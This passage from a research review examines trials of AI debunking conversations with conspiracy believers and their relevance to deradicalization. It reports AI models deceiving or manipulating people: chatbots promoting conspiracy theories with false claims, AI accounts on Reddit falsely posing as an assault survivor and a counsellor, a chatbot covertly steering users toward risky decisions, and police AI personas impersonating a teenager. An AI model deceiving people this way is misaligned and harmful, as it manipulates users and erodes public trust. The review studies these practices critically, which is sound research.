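Staff had to explain the purpose of the conversation only if someone asked. Seven people asked, and all seven then broke off contact or became aggressive. People who ask are probably suspicious already, so others might have reacted better to an honest introduction. Still, losing contact with people was a drawback of the approach, and a trial in which staff explain the purpose from the start might get far fewer replies. These results don't settle whether hiding the purpose is acceptable.

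### Trials outside the laboratory

Of the 30 reports that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, only three directly measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups, and their results were mixed or showed no significant difference.

The best of the three was a field experiment with a radio drama in West Africa. Listeners scored slightly lower than the control group on justifying violence (1.42 compared with 1.47), and more of them intended to cooperate with the police (63 compared with 58 per cent). Their attitudes to extremism did not differ from the control group's. In a trial of a social media campaign in Indonesia, participants' answers on living in separate communities and judging people by appearance worsened. A Nigerian trial of radio programmes found almost no effects, although listeners came to see being a role model as more important.

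Evidence of long-term effects remains weak for digital work in general. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, points out that engagement figures often capture only short-term changes in behaviour.

A recent trial on X in Nigeria shows that much better evidence is possible. Researchers targeted 73,136 users who had previously engaged with hateful content and randomly varied who received a 42-second video of Nigerian celebrities promoting tolerance. They tracked what users posted and shared during and after the campaign, rather than asking about their views. The video reduced hateful posts and limited their spread.

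This trial avoids two usual weaknesses, since the participants had already engaged with hate and the researchers observed their behaviour directly. However, hateful posts about other ethnic groups are far more common than support for terrorism, and people may post less hate without feeling less of it. Unlike a debunking dialogue, a video also cannot be tailored to each person's reasons for their beliefs.

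## Controlled experiments in which AI argues with conspiracy believers

Since 2024, the researchers Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have tested debunking conversations with AI in randomized trials with thousands of Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The trials are good evidence that a few minutes of argument can make believers less sure of the theory. There is very little evidence on whether these conversations also reduce support for violence, and so far researchers have found no such effect.

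### How the conversations work

Most earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs gave everyone the same message. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that these attempts failed because believers often know a lot about their theory and have reasons for it that a standard rebuttal never mentions. They tested the idea on 2,190 believers, using the following steps:

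1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, a model made by OpenAI, restated the belief in one sentence.
3. The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people who gave it at least 50.
4. Chance decided whether the participant then discussed the theory with the model or talked to it about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. In the debunking version, the model received the participant's reasons and rating, along with an instruction to change their mind. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.
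5. The participant rated the same sentence again.

In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. In both, people who discussed their theory lost about 20 per cent of their original belief.

The researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. About 14 per cent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original rating, the debunking group would have been 12.7 points below the control group.

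The model also seems to have been accurate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. About 1 per cent of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments, and on average, their belief in it did not fall.

The effect sizes (d) were 1.15 and 0.79, far above the average of 0.38 for counter-narratives. Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose only participants who started in the upper half of the scale. Their first ratings were therefore close together, which makes the standard deviation small and d large. In a later experiment by the same team, the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. A fall of 10.9 points is 0.70 standard deviations using the earlier value and 0.44 using the later one. It is therefore safer to use scale points than d when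 comparing these trials with other research.

### Facts did most of the work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot changes people's minds because of its facts, friendliness, apparent neutrality or length. They ran two experiments with 2,193 believers in total. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
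|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model had instructions to be brief | 13.8 |
| Model had instructions to avoid evidence and reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. Without evidence, the model mostly used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks to think about the victims. Conversations in this version averaged fewer than one specific factual claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

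The instruction to avoid evidence removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered most. The model built much less rapport when it was told to inform or to be brief, but those versions worked about as well as the standard one, which suggests that warmth was not the main reason the conversations worked. Caseworkers need a client's trust partly to keep the client coming back for months, whereas these participants had only one short conversation.

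The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and included a control group. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group, so regression to the mean explains very little of the drop. Belief fell by 11.8 points in another group, whose members received a single message tailored to their reasons and could not reply. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the researchers estimate that the message had 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 per cent.

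Conversation may matter more for political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, among British adults, dialogue was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a static message.

People in the standard group became less sure, but most did not abandon their theory. Their average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9, which is still on the "true" side of the scale. Of those who started above the midpoint, 23 per cent ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent in the control group.

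### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Participants who knew that the AI would try to change their minds still moved by 9.1 points. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to be open about a chatbot's purpose, but the experiment was too small to show that openness doesn't reduce the effect. This group had only 132 people, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect.

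Adjusted for starting beliefs, the best estimate is that disclosure reduced the effect by 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. The researchers put the chance that disclosure preserved at least half of the effect at 97 per cent or more. So disclosure probably doesn't make a debunking dialogue ineffective, but it might weaken it noticeably.

Other kinds of warning do seem to weaken AI persuasion. In an American experiment with 2,144 people, the strongest message about possible political bias in AI models reduced the effect of a short ChatGPT conversation by 28 per cent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested general warnings before political conversations, and one of its studies also told some people about the model's specific motives. A warning of bias gives people a reason to doubt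 the source, which a plain statement of purpose may not do. But an extremist who already distrusts the authorities may hear "this chatbot wants to change your mind" as a warning of bias.

### Believers who moved less

People who distrusted AI still changed their minds, but by less. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with an effect about 2 points larger. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the conversation reduced belief by 10.7 points.

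It seems likely that AI has more trouble changing beliefs that matter more to people. In the 2024 experiments by Costello and colleagues, the effect was significantly weaker for beliefs that people rated as more important, and it was only 5.8 points among those who gave the highest possible rating. *Just the Facts* found an effect of 9.8 points among people who called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world, and 14.7 points among everyone else, but that difference could be due to chance.

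*Just the Facts* also asked participants how many of their friends and relatives agreed with the conspiracy theory. Kruglanski's theory predicts that a supportive network will protect a belief. The researchers found no clear sign of this, and the conversation still had an effect of 7.3 points among the quarter of participants whose friends and relatives agreed most.

The uncertainty is large, though. The best estimate is that moving from no agreement among friends and relatives to complete agreement would reduce the effect by 6.5 points, or about half, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19 points to an increase of 6. The experiment therefore shows that people with like-minded friends can change their minds, but it leaves open whether their friends make a difference. Friends who share a theory about President Kennedy's death are also unlikely to punish someone for dropping it,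 whereas an armed group might.

There was little sign of backlash. The researchers searched the 2024 data for groups of people who responded differently, and belief fell in every group they identified, by about 7 to 21 points on average. This does not rule out backlash in a few individuals.

### Conspiracy theories about Jews

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test and much closer to extremism. In November 2025, Rand announced a trial with 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues randomly divided them into three groups. One group debated a theory they believed with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another talked to Claude about working from home. The third did the same, then read a message stating that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy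 theory and that such theories are dangerous.

Participants' reasons varied widely, which helps explain why a tailored reply might work better than a standard one. Sixty per cent of the claims supporting the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing America's population, came from only one person each.

The debate lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated conversation and by 9.3 points compared with the warning message, so the warning alone lowered it by about 4 points. Because the warning made the desired answer obvious, its smaller effect suggests that participants in the debate were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. This evidence isn't conclusive, since several rounds of argument may put more pressure on a person to agree than one short message does.

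The debate worked less well for the quarter of participants who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly overall, and for those who viewed Jews least favourably. Anyone running a programme against extremism would most want to reach these people.

The researchers also asked participants to rate how favourably they viewed Jews from 0 to 100. On average, the debate made no significant difference. Among the 266 people who started below 50, it raised favourability by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated conversation. The two results are compatible because a 7.3-point gain in about a fifth of the sample raises the overall average by only 1.6 points.

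The researchers report that the gain was 25 per cent of the group's starting level, so these people began at about 29 and ended at about 37. They still viewed Jews unfavourably, but this is one of the most hopeful results in the research because correcting a factual belief also improved attitudes towards the people it concerned.

### How much was left after a month

About five weeks later, 896 of the 1,224 participants answered a follow-up survey. Rabb and colleagues report two figures for how much of the change in belief remained, 80 per cent and 49 per cent.

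The 80 per cent figure comes from the average ratings of the people who had debated their theory. These were 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 immediately after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so

- immediate fall = 82.3 − 67.4 = 14.9
- fall at the follow-up = 82.3 − 70.3 = 12.0
- persistence = 12.0 ÷ 14.9 ≈ 80 per cent.

The 49 per cent figure comes from a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity changes with another. The regression used data from all three groups to predict each person's change after a month from their immediate change. If two people start at 80, and one drops by 20 points during the experiment while the other stays at 80, the regression predicts they will be 0.49 × 20 = 9.8 points apart at the follow-up.

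The figures differ mainly because belief also fell over the month among people who had never debated their theory, which Rabb and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. At the follow-up, the debate group was still 12 points below its starting level. If the control group had dropped by 6 points by then, for example, the debate group would probably have lost 6 of its 12 points anyway. The debate would then account for only the other 6, or about 46 per cent of the original 13.1-point difference.

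The 80 per cent figure therefore includes some decline that would have happened without the conversation. The 49 per cent figure may be somewhat too low, because people do not place a slider in the same spot each time, and this random error weakens the link between the two changes. The share of the effect that lasted is probably closer to half than to four-fifths.

At the follow-up, participants who had debated their theory still believed it significantly less than those who had not. Among people who had initially viewed Jews unfavourably, favourability did not differ significantly between the groups, so the improvement in their attitudes may not have lasted.

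Retaining half of the effect is a weaker result than that of the 2024 study, in which almost all of the change remained after two months. It is slightly better than the result for political opinions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, where 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month.

### Theories only a few days old

If AI changes believers' minds mainly by giving them facts, it should struggle with a conspiracy theory about an event that has just happened. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They ran each experiment within about a week and a half of the event, with 472 and 1,042 believers respectively. Some debated their theory with one of Google's Gemini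 models, some read a list of known facts, and the rest discussed cats and dogs.

The debate reduced belief by about 7 points in both experiments compared with the conversation about pets, and by about 6 points compared with the list. That is roughly half the effect in the antisemitism trial. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more often stressed uncertainty, asked questions and recommended reliable sources. So AI can reduce belief even when few facts are available, though perhaps not by as much.

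The model is also more likely to make mistakes about new events. In 34 conversations about Kirk, it wrongly told participants that he had not been murdered. These errors barely affected the average result, but a similar mistake could end a conversation with an extremist and confirm the person's suspicions about the source.

Later surveys tested whether the debates had made people more sceptical of new conspiracy theories. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, participants from the earlier debate were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48). But debating theories about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about a Michigan church shooting a few weeks later. The evidence that the debates made people more sceptical in general is therefore weak.

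### Reasons for optimism about extremists

The researchers have good reason to be hopeful. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories met such deep needs that facts could hardly change believers' minds. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that, according to Costello, the effect was four to five times larger than the team expected. It appeared among people who were certain of their theory and people who distrusted AI, and for politically charged beliefs such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Costello told Bittel that the results are "cause for optimism about individual people's propensity and willingness to update their beliefs".

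The team attributes its results to believers rarely hearing good counter-arguments to their own particular reasons. Few people know enough about the melting point of steel or the Apollo flag to answer a determined believer, and even fewer have the patience. If this is right, some extremists may also hold false beliefs that nobody has properly challenged. The results count against a strong version of Kruglanski's theory, in which argument alone achieves almost nothing, but they are compatible with a weaker version in which needs and networks make some beliefs harder to change.

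The participants were nevertheless very different from committed extremists. They were paid members of online survey panels. In *Just the Facts*, they did not know when they signed up that the study was about conspiracy theories, so it did not attract only people keen to debate them. Even though they were paid, 32 people in the Trump experiment left the debate before the end, compared with three who left the conversation about pets and none who left the list of facts. Someone who is angry, unpaid and afraid of the police would probably leave sooner.

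Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested people who take part in conspiracy groups or events and that many entrenched believers are unlikely to talk to such a chatbot.

The main outcome was also only a rating. The 2024 study asked about a few intentions, and people who had debated their theory became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it. Their intention to join a protest supporting it fell slightly, but not significantly, perhaps because few had wanted to protest before the debate. Researchers can measure real actions in this kind of trial. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) recorded whether participants signed real British petitions after talking to an AI.

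### Believing a conspiracy is not supporting violence

A person might believe both that a secret group is replacing the population and that this justifies killing people. A model can answer the first belief with evidence because it is a factual claim, but the second is a moral judgement and may persist even if the person gives up the first. The version without facts did poorly, which is a reason to doubt that a model would do as well with moral appeals. But AI conversations do change political opinions, which also involve values, so they might also change moral beliefs.

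Conspiracy theories have some connection to violence. *Understanding Violent Radicalization and Conspiracy Belief in Dutch Youth Aged 16–25* summarises studies that link belief in theories about 5G phone masts to intentions to burn the masts down, and belief in QAnon to support for violent protest. In one experiment, people who imagined living in a society full of conspiracies expressed more violent intentions than people who imagined one with few.

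*Linking conspiracy beliefs with violence* (Belton, Mulholland and Murphy, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and found only a weak association between conspiracy beliefs and violent attitudes. It found hardly any research on violent behaviour, and that research covered only extremist offenders.

Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski (2024), in *The relationship between conspiracy theory beliefs and political violence*, examined 44 conspiracy theories in an American survey. The average correlation between belief and support for political violence was 0.30, according to Conspiracy Watch, a website that monitors conspiracy theories. Differences in belief therefore account for about 9 per cent of the variation in support. The link was stronger for unpopular theories, such as those that play down the Holocaust, so debunking these might matter more than debunking theories about Kennedy.

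A Dutch study shows that belief alone is a poor guide to who is dangerous. In *Physically aggressive conspiracy believers often faced various psycho-social problems*, van der Velden, van Dam and colleagues (2026) compared 129 conspiracy believers who reported physical aggression in the past year with 139 who reported none. The two groups believed in conspiracies about equally strongly, but the aggressive believers were far more likely to have psychological and social problems. Several months earlier, 37 of them had reported severe anxiety or depression, compared with three of the others. Forty-nine had at least four of the six problems measured, such as money trouble or a lack of emotional support, compared with four of the others.

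The aggression in this study included threats and hitting back in a fight, which are much less serious than terrorism. The study also cannot prove that the problems caused the aggression. But if two people believe the same theory and only one is violent, weakening that belief may not address the reason for the violence. Help with debt or depression might do more to prevent it, as the better evaluations of deradicalization programmes also suggest.

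### Trials that measured support for violence

At least two trials of AI conversations have measured support for violence, and neither found a meaningful change. In one of them, the Kirk experiment, participants answered four questions, such as how far their own side would be justified in using violence to advance its political goals. Average support was 12.1 out of 100 among people who had debated their theory, 12.0 among those who had talked about pets and 9.9 among those who had read the list of facts.

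This is weak evidence that such conversations have no effect, because support was already so low that it had little room to fall. The effect might also have been too small for the trial to detect. Suppose that the whole correlation of 0.30 exists because conspiracy beliefs cause support for violence, which is a generous assumption. A conversation that lowered belief by half a standard deviation would then lower support for violence by

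0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations.

Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 700 people in each group. The Kirk experiment had about 520 in the debate group and 260 in each of the others.

The other trial was about political polarization, not conspiracy theories. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. People felt warmer towards the opposing party after a chatbot posing as one of its members agreed with them, but their support for partisan violence did not fall meaningfully. Nearly all the improvements in how people saw the two parties had disappeared a month later.

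A better trial would recruit people because they support violence, just as Costello's team recruited people because they believed a conspiracy theory. But real supporters are hard to identify. If 2 per cent of a survey panel really support political violence and another 3 per cent say they do by accident or as a joke, three-fifths of the recruits would not support violence, and their answers would probably become more moderate whether or not they talked to the AI. Researchers could exclude many of them by asking the same questions on two different days and inviting only people who supported violence both times. They would need to screen many thousands of people, but online panels are large enough for that.

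## What happens when the persuader hides its identity, its purpose or the truth

A persuader can deceive people about its identity, its purpose or the facts. A government that secretly pays a charity to publish an accurate video hides only its own role. A chatbot that poses as a trauma counsellor, conceals that it is meant to change someone's mind and invents statistics deceives in all three ways. These deceptions have different effects in experiments, but the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when people discover they were deceived.

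### Who is speaking

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither what participants were told nor instructing the model to write more like a human made a significant difference.

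When the partner was labelled an "expert", 45 per cent of participants made comments showing that they thought it was human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Dropout was higher under the expert label (47.5 compared with 42.7 per cent).

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot was more persuasive under a false human identity. Their 554 American and British participants disliked the Covid vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about Covid. Some debated the chatbot knowing it was an AI. Others debated it too but thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.9 points under the AI label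 and by 13.8 points under the human one, compared with an unrelated conversation.

This gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Each of the three groups ended up with about 185 people, so roughly a third of those who received the false label had doubts. If those 87 did not change their minds at all, the average fall among everyone who received the false label was only about

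13.8 × 185 ÷ (185 + 87) ≈ 9.4 points.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because health matters more to people personally and because the public has become warier of chatbots. Participants saw the partner that was openly an AI as less neutral and as a greater threat to their freedom, which should produce more reactance.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice on British adults, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without the notice and 13.1 points with it. At least 98 per cent of people in every group realized they had talked to an AI, so the notice gave them little new information.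 Disclosure therefore seems to do little to weaken persuasion where people already expect a machine, but it may weaken it more where they would otherwise assume they were talking to a person.

### What the speaker wants

Hiding the persuader's aim seems to matter more than hiding its identity. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment of 1,500 people saw the same AI notice along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal. Attitudes in this group moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two. This group also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI notice alone did not turn people against the campaign.

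In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found no detectable loss of effect when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, though the test could detect only large differences. This may be compatible with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, because their participants learned that the chatbot had a goal and had been told to hide it. Those participants also discussed policies, and people may discount an interested party more readily on policy than on questions of fact. A programme that states its purpose plainly and has no secret instructions might lose much less than half of its effect.

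Finding out during the conversation can weaken the persuasion more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money. For about half of them, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that it could be manipulative. From then on, the screen labelled its manipulative replies, and users could click to see the tactic and the hidden motive. Beliefs in this group moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's goal. The word "manipulative" probably accounts for some of this, but an extremist who discovered a covert chatbot would be unlikely to use a milder word.

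### Whether the facts are true

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o.

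| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard model with permission to lie | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard model with instructions to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |

Models allowed to lie were about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Instructing the models to be accurate reduced their effect when promoting the theories by roughly two-thirds and left debunking largely intact. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where a model was instructed to promote a theory accurately, it failed to promote it, often because it started listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

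The results in the right-hand column give no reason to think that lying to extremists for a good cause helps. With its safeguards removed, the debunking model made false claims about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when it had to be accurate, but the extra falsehoods produced no detectable gain. The three versions ran in separate experiments, so this comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

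True statements can also mislead. Even the accurate model raised belief in a theory by 4.6 points when it argued for it, partly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An official campaign could do the same by describing all of an armed group's crimes and none of those committed by the army that fought it. Viewers who had lived through the war would feel deceived even though every statement was true.

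Correction worked well. After the conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant was unsure at first whether the government controls behaviour with aircraft trails. Their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the false arguments, then fell to 10 after the correction. But participants were corrected immediately, by the people responsible for the lie, and someone who meets the same lie online may never see a correction.

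The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models of the time. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. An organisation that wants an honest chatbot therefore has to test the model it plans to use.

People could not tell from the conversation that they were being deceived. In the first experiment, participants rated the model that promoted conspiracy theories as no more biased than the one that debunked them, and as more collaborative. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation with the promoting model, and by 0.37 points after one with the debunking model. Participants gave these answers before they learned of the deception.

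### Deceptions that came to light

The British government's Research, Information and Communications Unit (Ricu), which the Home Office set up in 2007, hid its role in messages to British Muslims. A London PR company produced dozens of websites, leaflets, videos and social media pages for Ricu, according to IBTimes UK, and one campaign, Help for Syria, delivered leaflets to 760,000 homes. Statewatch's *UK ‘grassroots’ anti-extremism campaign produced by Home Office* notes that a Home Office catalogue from March 2015, marked "Not for public discourse", lists the campaign #MakingAStand as a "RICU Product".

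Middle East Eye's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'* reports that Breakthrough Media, a company with close links to Ricu, was behind several campaigns that looked like the work of independent groups. Many people had described one of them, Fightback Starts Here, as "Muslim-led". According to Statewatch, some charities that fronted such campaigns did not know about Breakthrough's role.

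The Guardian and the campaign group CAGE exposed these arrangements in May 2016. The Guardian's article, available as Middle East Forum's *Revealed*, reports that a unit privately boasted of working at "industrial pace and scale" and that critics feared it would alienate Muslims. *Written evidence submitted by Professor David Miller and Dr Narzanin Massoumi*, presented to a parliamentary committee, describes two groups whose closeness to the Home Office seemed to undermine claims that they were independent.

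Ricu carried on, and about 15 years after its founding it signed a £1 million contract for media monitoring and was advertising for three campaign managers, according to Prevent Watch's *Home Office’s secretive anti-extremism RICU £1m deal*. The title claim of CAGE's *The Home Office is creating mistrust within Muslim civil society* is plausible, but CAGE opposes the policy and offers no measurements. Without surveys from before and after the exposure, researchers can only infer the damage to trust.

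Researchers at the University of Zurich hid both the identity and the purpose of an AI persuader. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released. In 43 per cent of them, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own. It posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. To tailor the replies, the researchers also used AI to infer users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts.

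The researchers revealed this themselves, in what they called a "disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). They wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum's 3.8 million users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university stood by its approval of the study, but the lead researcher received a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

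The Zurich team apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The deception had some success, with each account reportedly earning 6 to 12 "deltas", the forum's mark for a changed mind. The anger afterwards is well documented, but it is less clear how many members left the forum or now suspect every stranger who disagrees with them.

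American police departments near the Mexican border have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, a system of AI personas made by the company Massive Blue. Overwatch's targets include suspected traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists. The system scans social media for possible suspects and then adopts a persona, such as a 14-year-old boy, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*. Journalists exposed it through dozens of public records requests. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reports that Overwatch had led to no known arrests as of the summer before the article appeared.

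Overwatch gathers intelligence and does not try to change anyone's mind. But a young man with extremist views who has read about it has good reason to ignore any friendly stranger who messages him, including a real youth worker. This harm is also inferred, though the inference needs few assumptions.

### Why short experiments find so little cost

Most experiments on deception end before participants find out, or as soon as they do. Ballot's participants, for example, learned the truth after answering the last question. A deradicalization programme, by contrast, lasts for months and depends on the client coming back. More than half of the former prisoners Loesi interviewed called the bond with their caseworker a turning point.

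Suppose that a programme plans 20 meetings and that, after each one, there is a 5 per cent chance that the client discovers a deception and leaves for good. Only 36 per cent of clients would get through all 20 without finding out. The average client would attend

(1 − 0.95²⁰) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 12.8 meetings.

If clients of an open programme attended all 20 meetings, each meeting in the deceptive programme would have to do about 1.6 times as much good to make up for the lost meetings. An experiment with a single meeting would measure any benefit of the deception but not this loss.

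By the same calculation, if the meetings were equally useful, the deceptive programme would do more good overall when fewer than about 64 of every 100 people who joined it would have joined an open one. The dispute therefore depends largely on how many people openness puts off and how many eventually discover a deception, and nobody has good estimates of either for extremists. The assumed 5 per cent risk of discovery per meeting may be too low, given that about a third of the people in Ballot's human-label group had doubts during one short conversation. A newspaper investigation could also reveal the deception to every client at once, including the clients of honest charities.

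A few experiments have measured some of the harm this deception does. After Smith and colleagues told all their participants about the chatbot's hidden aim, the participants' general trust in AI fell, whether or not they had seen the warnings. They had all talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the conversation itself may have contributed to the fall. By contrast, trust rose among people who had been misled about conspiracy theories and did not yet know it.

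Suspicion alone can make people less willing to talk with an AI again. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that warnings of political bias made ChatGPT's arguments less persuasive and people less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again. The strongest warning lowered that willingness by 0.20 standard deviations and trust in AI chatbots by 0.10.

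These are modest effects on members of the public who had little at stake, and they concern trust in AI, not in a caseworker or charity. The closest evidence from extremists comes from ISD's Facebook trial, where a handful of people asked why a stranger was writing to them and all of them broke off contact or turned hostile. The belief that being found out would wreck a real programme is therefore mostly inferred from small effects like these and from interviews about the importance of trust. The inference is reasonable, but researchers could test it. They could pay volunteers for a series of conversations, reveal a hidden sponsor to a random half after the second, and count how many in each half return for the third.

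### The case for concealment

The best argument for concealment is that the people who most need to hear a message may refuse to listen to an official source. Someone who thinks the government is at war with Islam will not watch a Home Office video about Islamic State, however accurate it is. If the same video from an unknown charity stops even a few people from travelling to Syria, hiding who paid for it may seem justified.

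There is some evidence that persuaders lose some of their audience when they disclose their use of AI. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an account, identified in its profile as an AI, that fact-checked YouTube videos, including some from the "manosphere", a set of online communities often hostile to feminism. YouTube removed many of its first comments, possibly because they contained links or a disclosure that a bot wrote them. One user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis, although other comments did start debates. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed their use of AI.

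This is a serious argument, but it supports less secrecy than governments have used. If officials are poor messengers, a government can solve that problem by openly funding better ones. The Transnational Institute lists a dozen campaigns with some link to the Home Office, Ricu or Breakthrough. It objects to how they presented themselves, not to their message or to state support as such. An imam who says "the government pays for this project, and I decide what I say" will lose some listeners, but if the statement is true, the others will have no hidden government role to discover later.

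Disclosure also leaves much of the persuasive effect in place. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot still moved people by 6.3 points after they had read its secret instructions. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study and had to stay for at least two exchanges, so the experiment could not measure how many people would ignore an openly persuasive chatbot. Defenders of concealment may well be right that many would.

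A middle course is to start a conversation without a long declaration but answer truthfully when asked. Ballot's team partly did this, instructing its chatbot to admit to being an AI if asked. This is better than lying, but users still have to ask, and ISD's experience suggests that people who have to ask are already close to leaving. A short opening statement could tell them who runs the chatbot, what it is for and who can read the messages, so they wouldn't need to ask. Aldous, for example, discloses its monitoring.

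Undercover police work is easier to defend when officers have specific grounds to suspect someone of planning violence, because they aim to stop a crime and do not need the suspect's lasting trust. A deradicalization programme does need its clients' lasting trust, and those clients are unusually likely to look for hidden manipulation, since many extremist movements teach that the state secretly controls what people think. A covert government campaign makes that belief partly true. If it is exposed, recruiters gain evidence that a chatbot could not honestly refute.

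## Chatbots already used or planned for people drawn to extremism

A few organisations have begun using chatbots with people drawn to extremism or with their families. In 2025, former members of terrorist groups in Indonesia and the Philippines talked with Aldous, the most ambitious of these tools so far. All the published results come from the organisations that run the tools, and nobody else seems to have evaluated them. More is known about how ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT answer people with extremist views, because anyone can test those chatbots.

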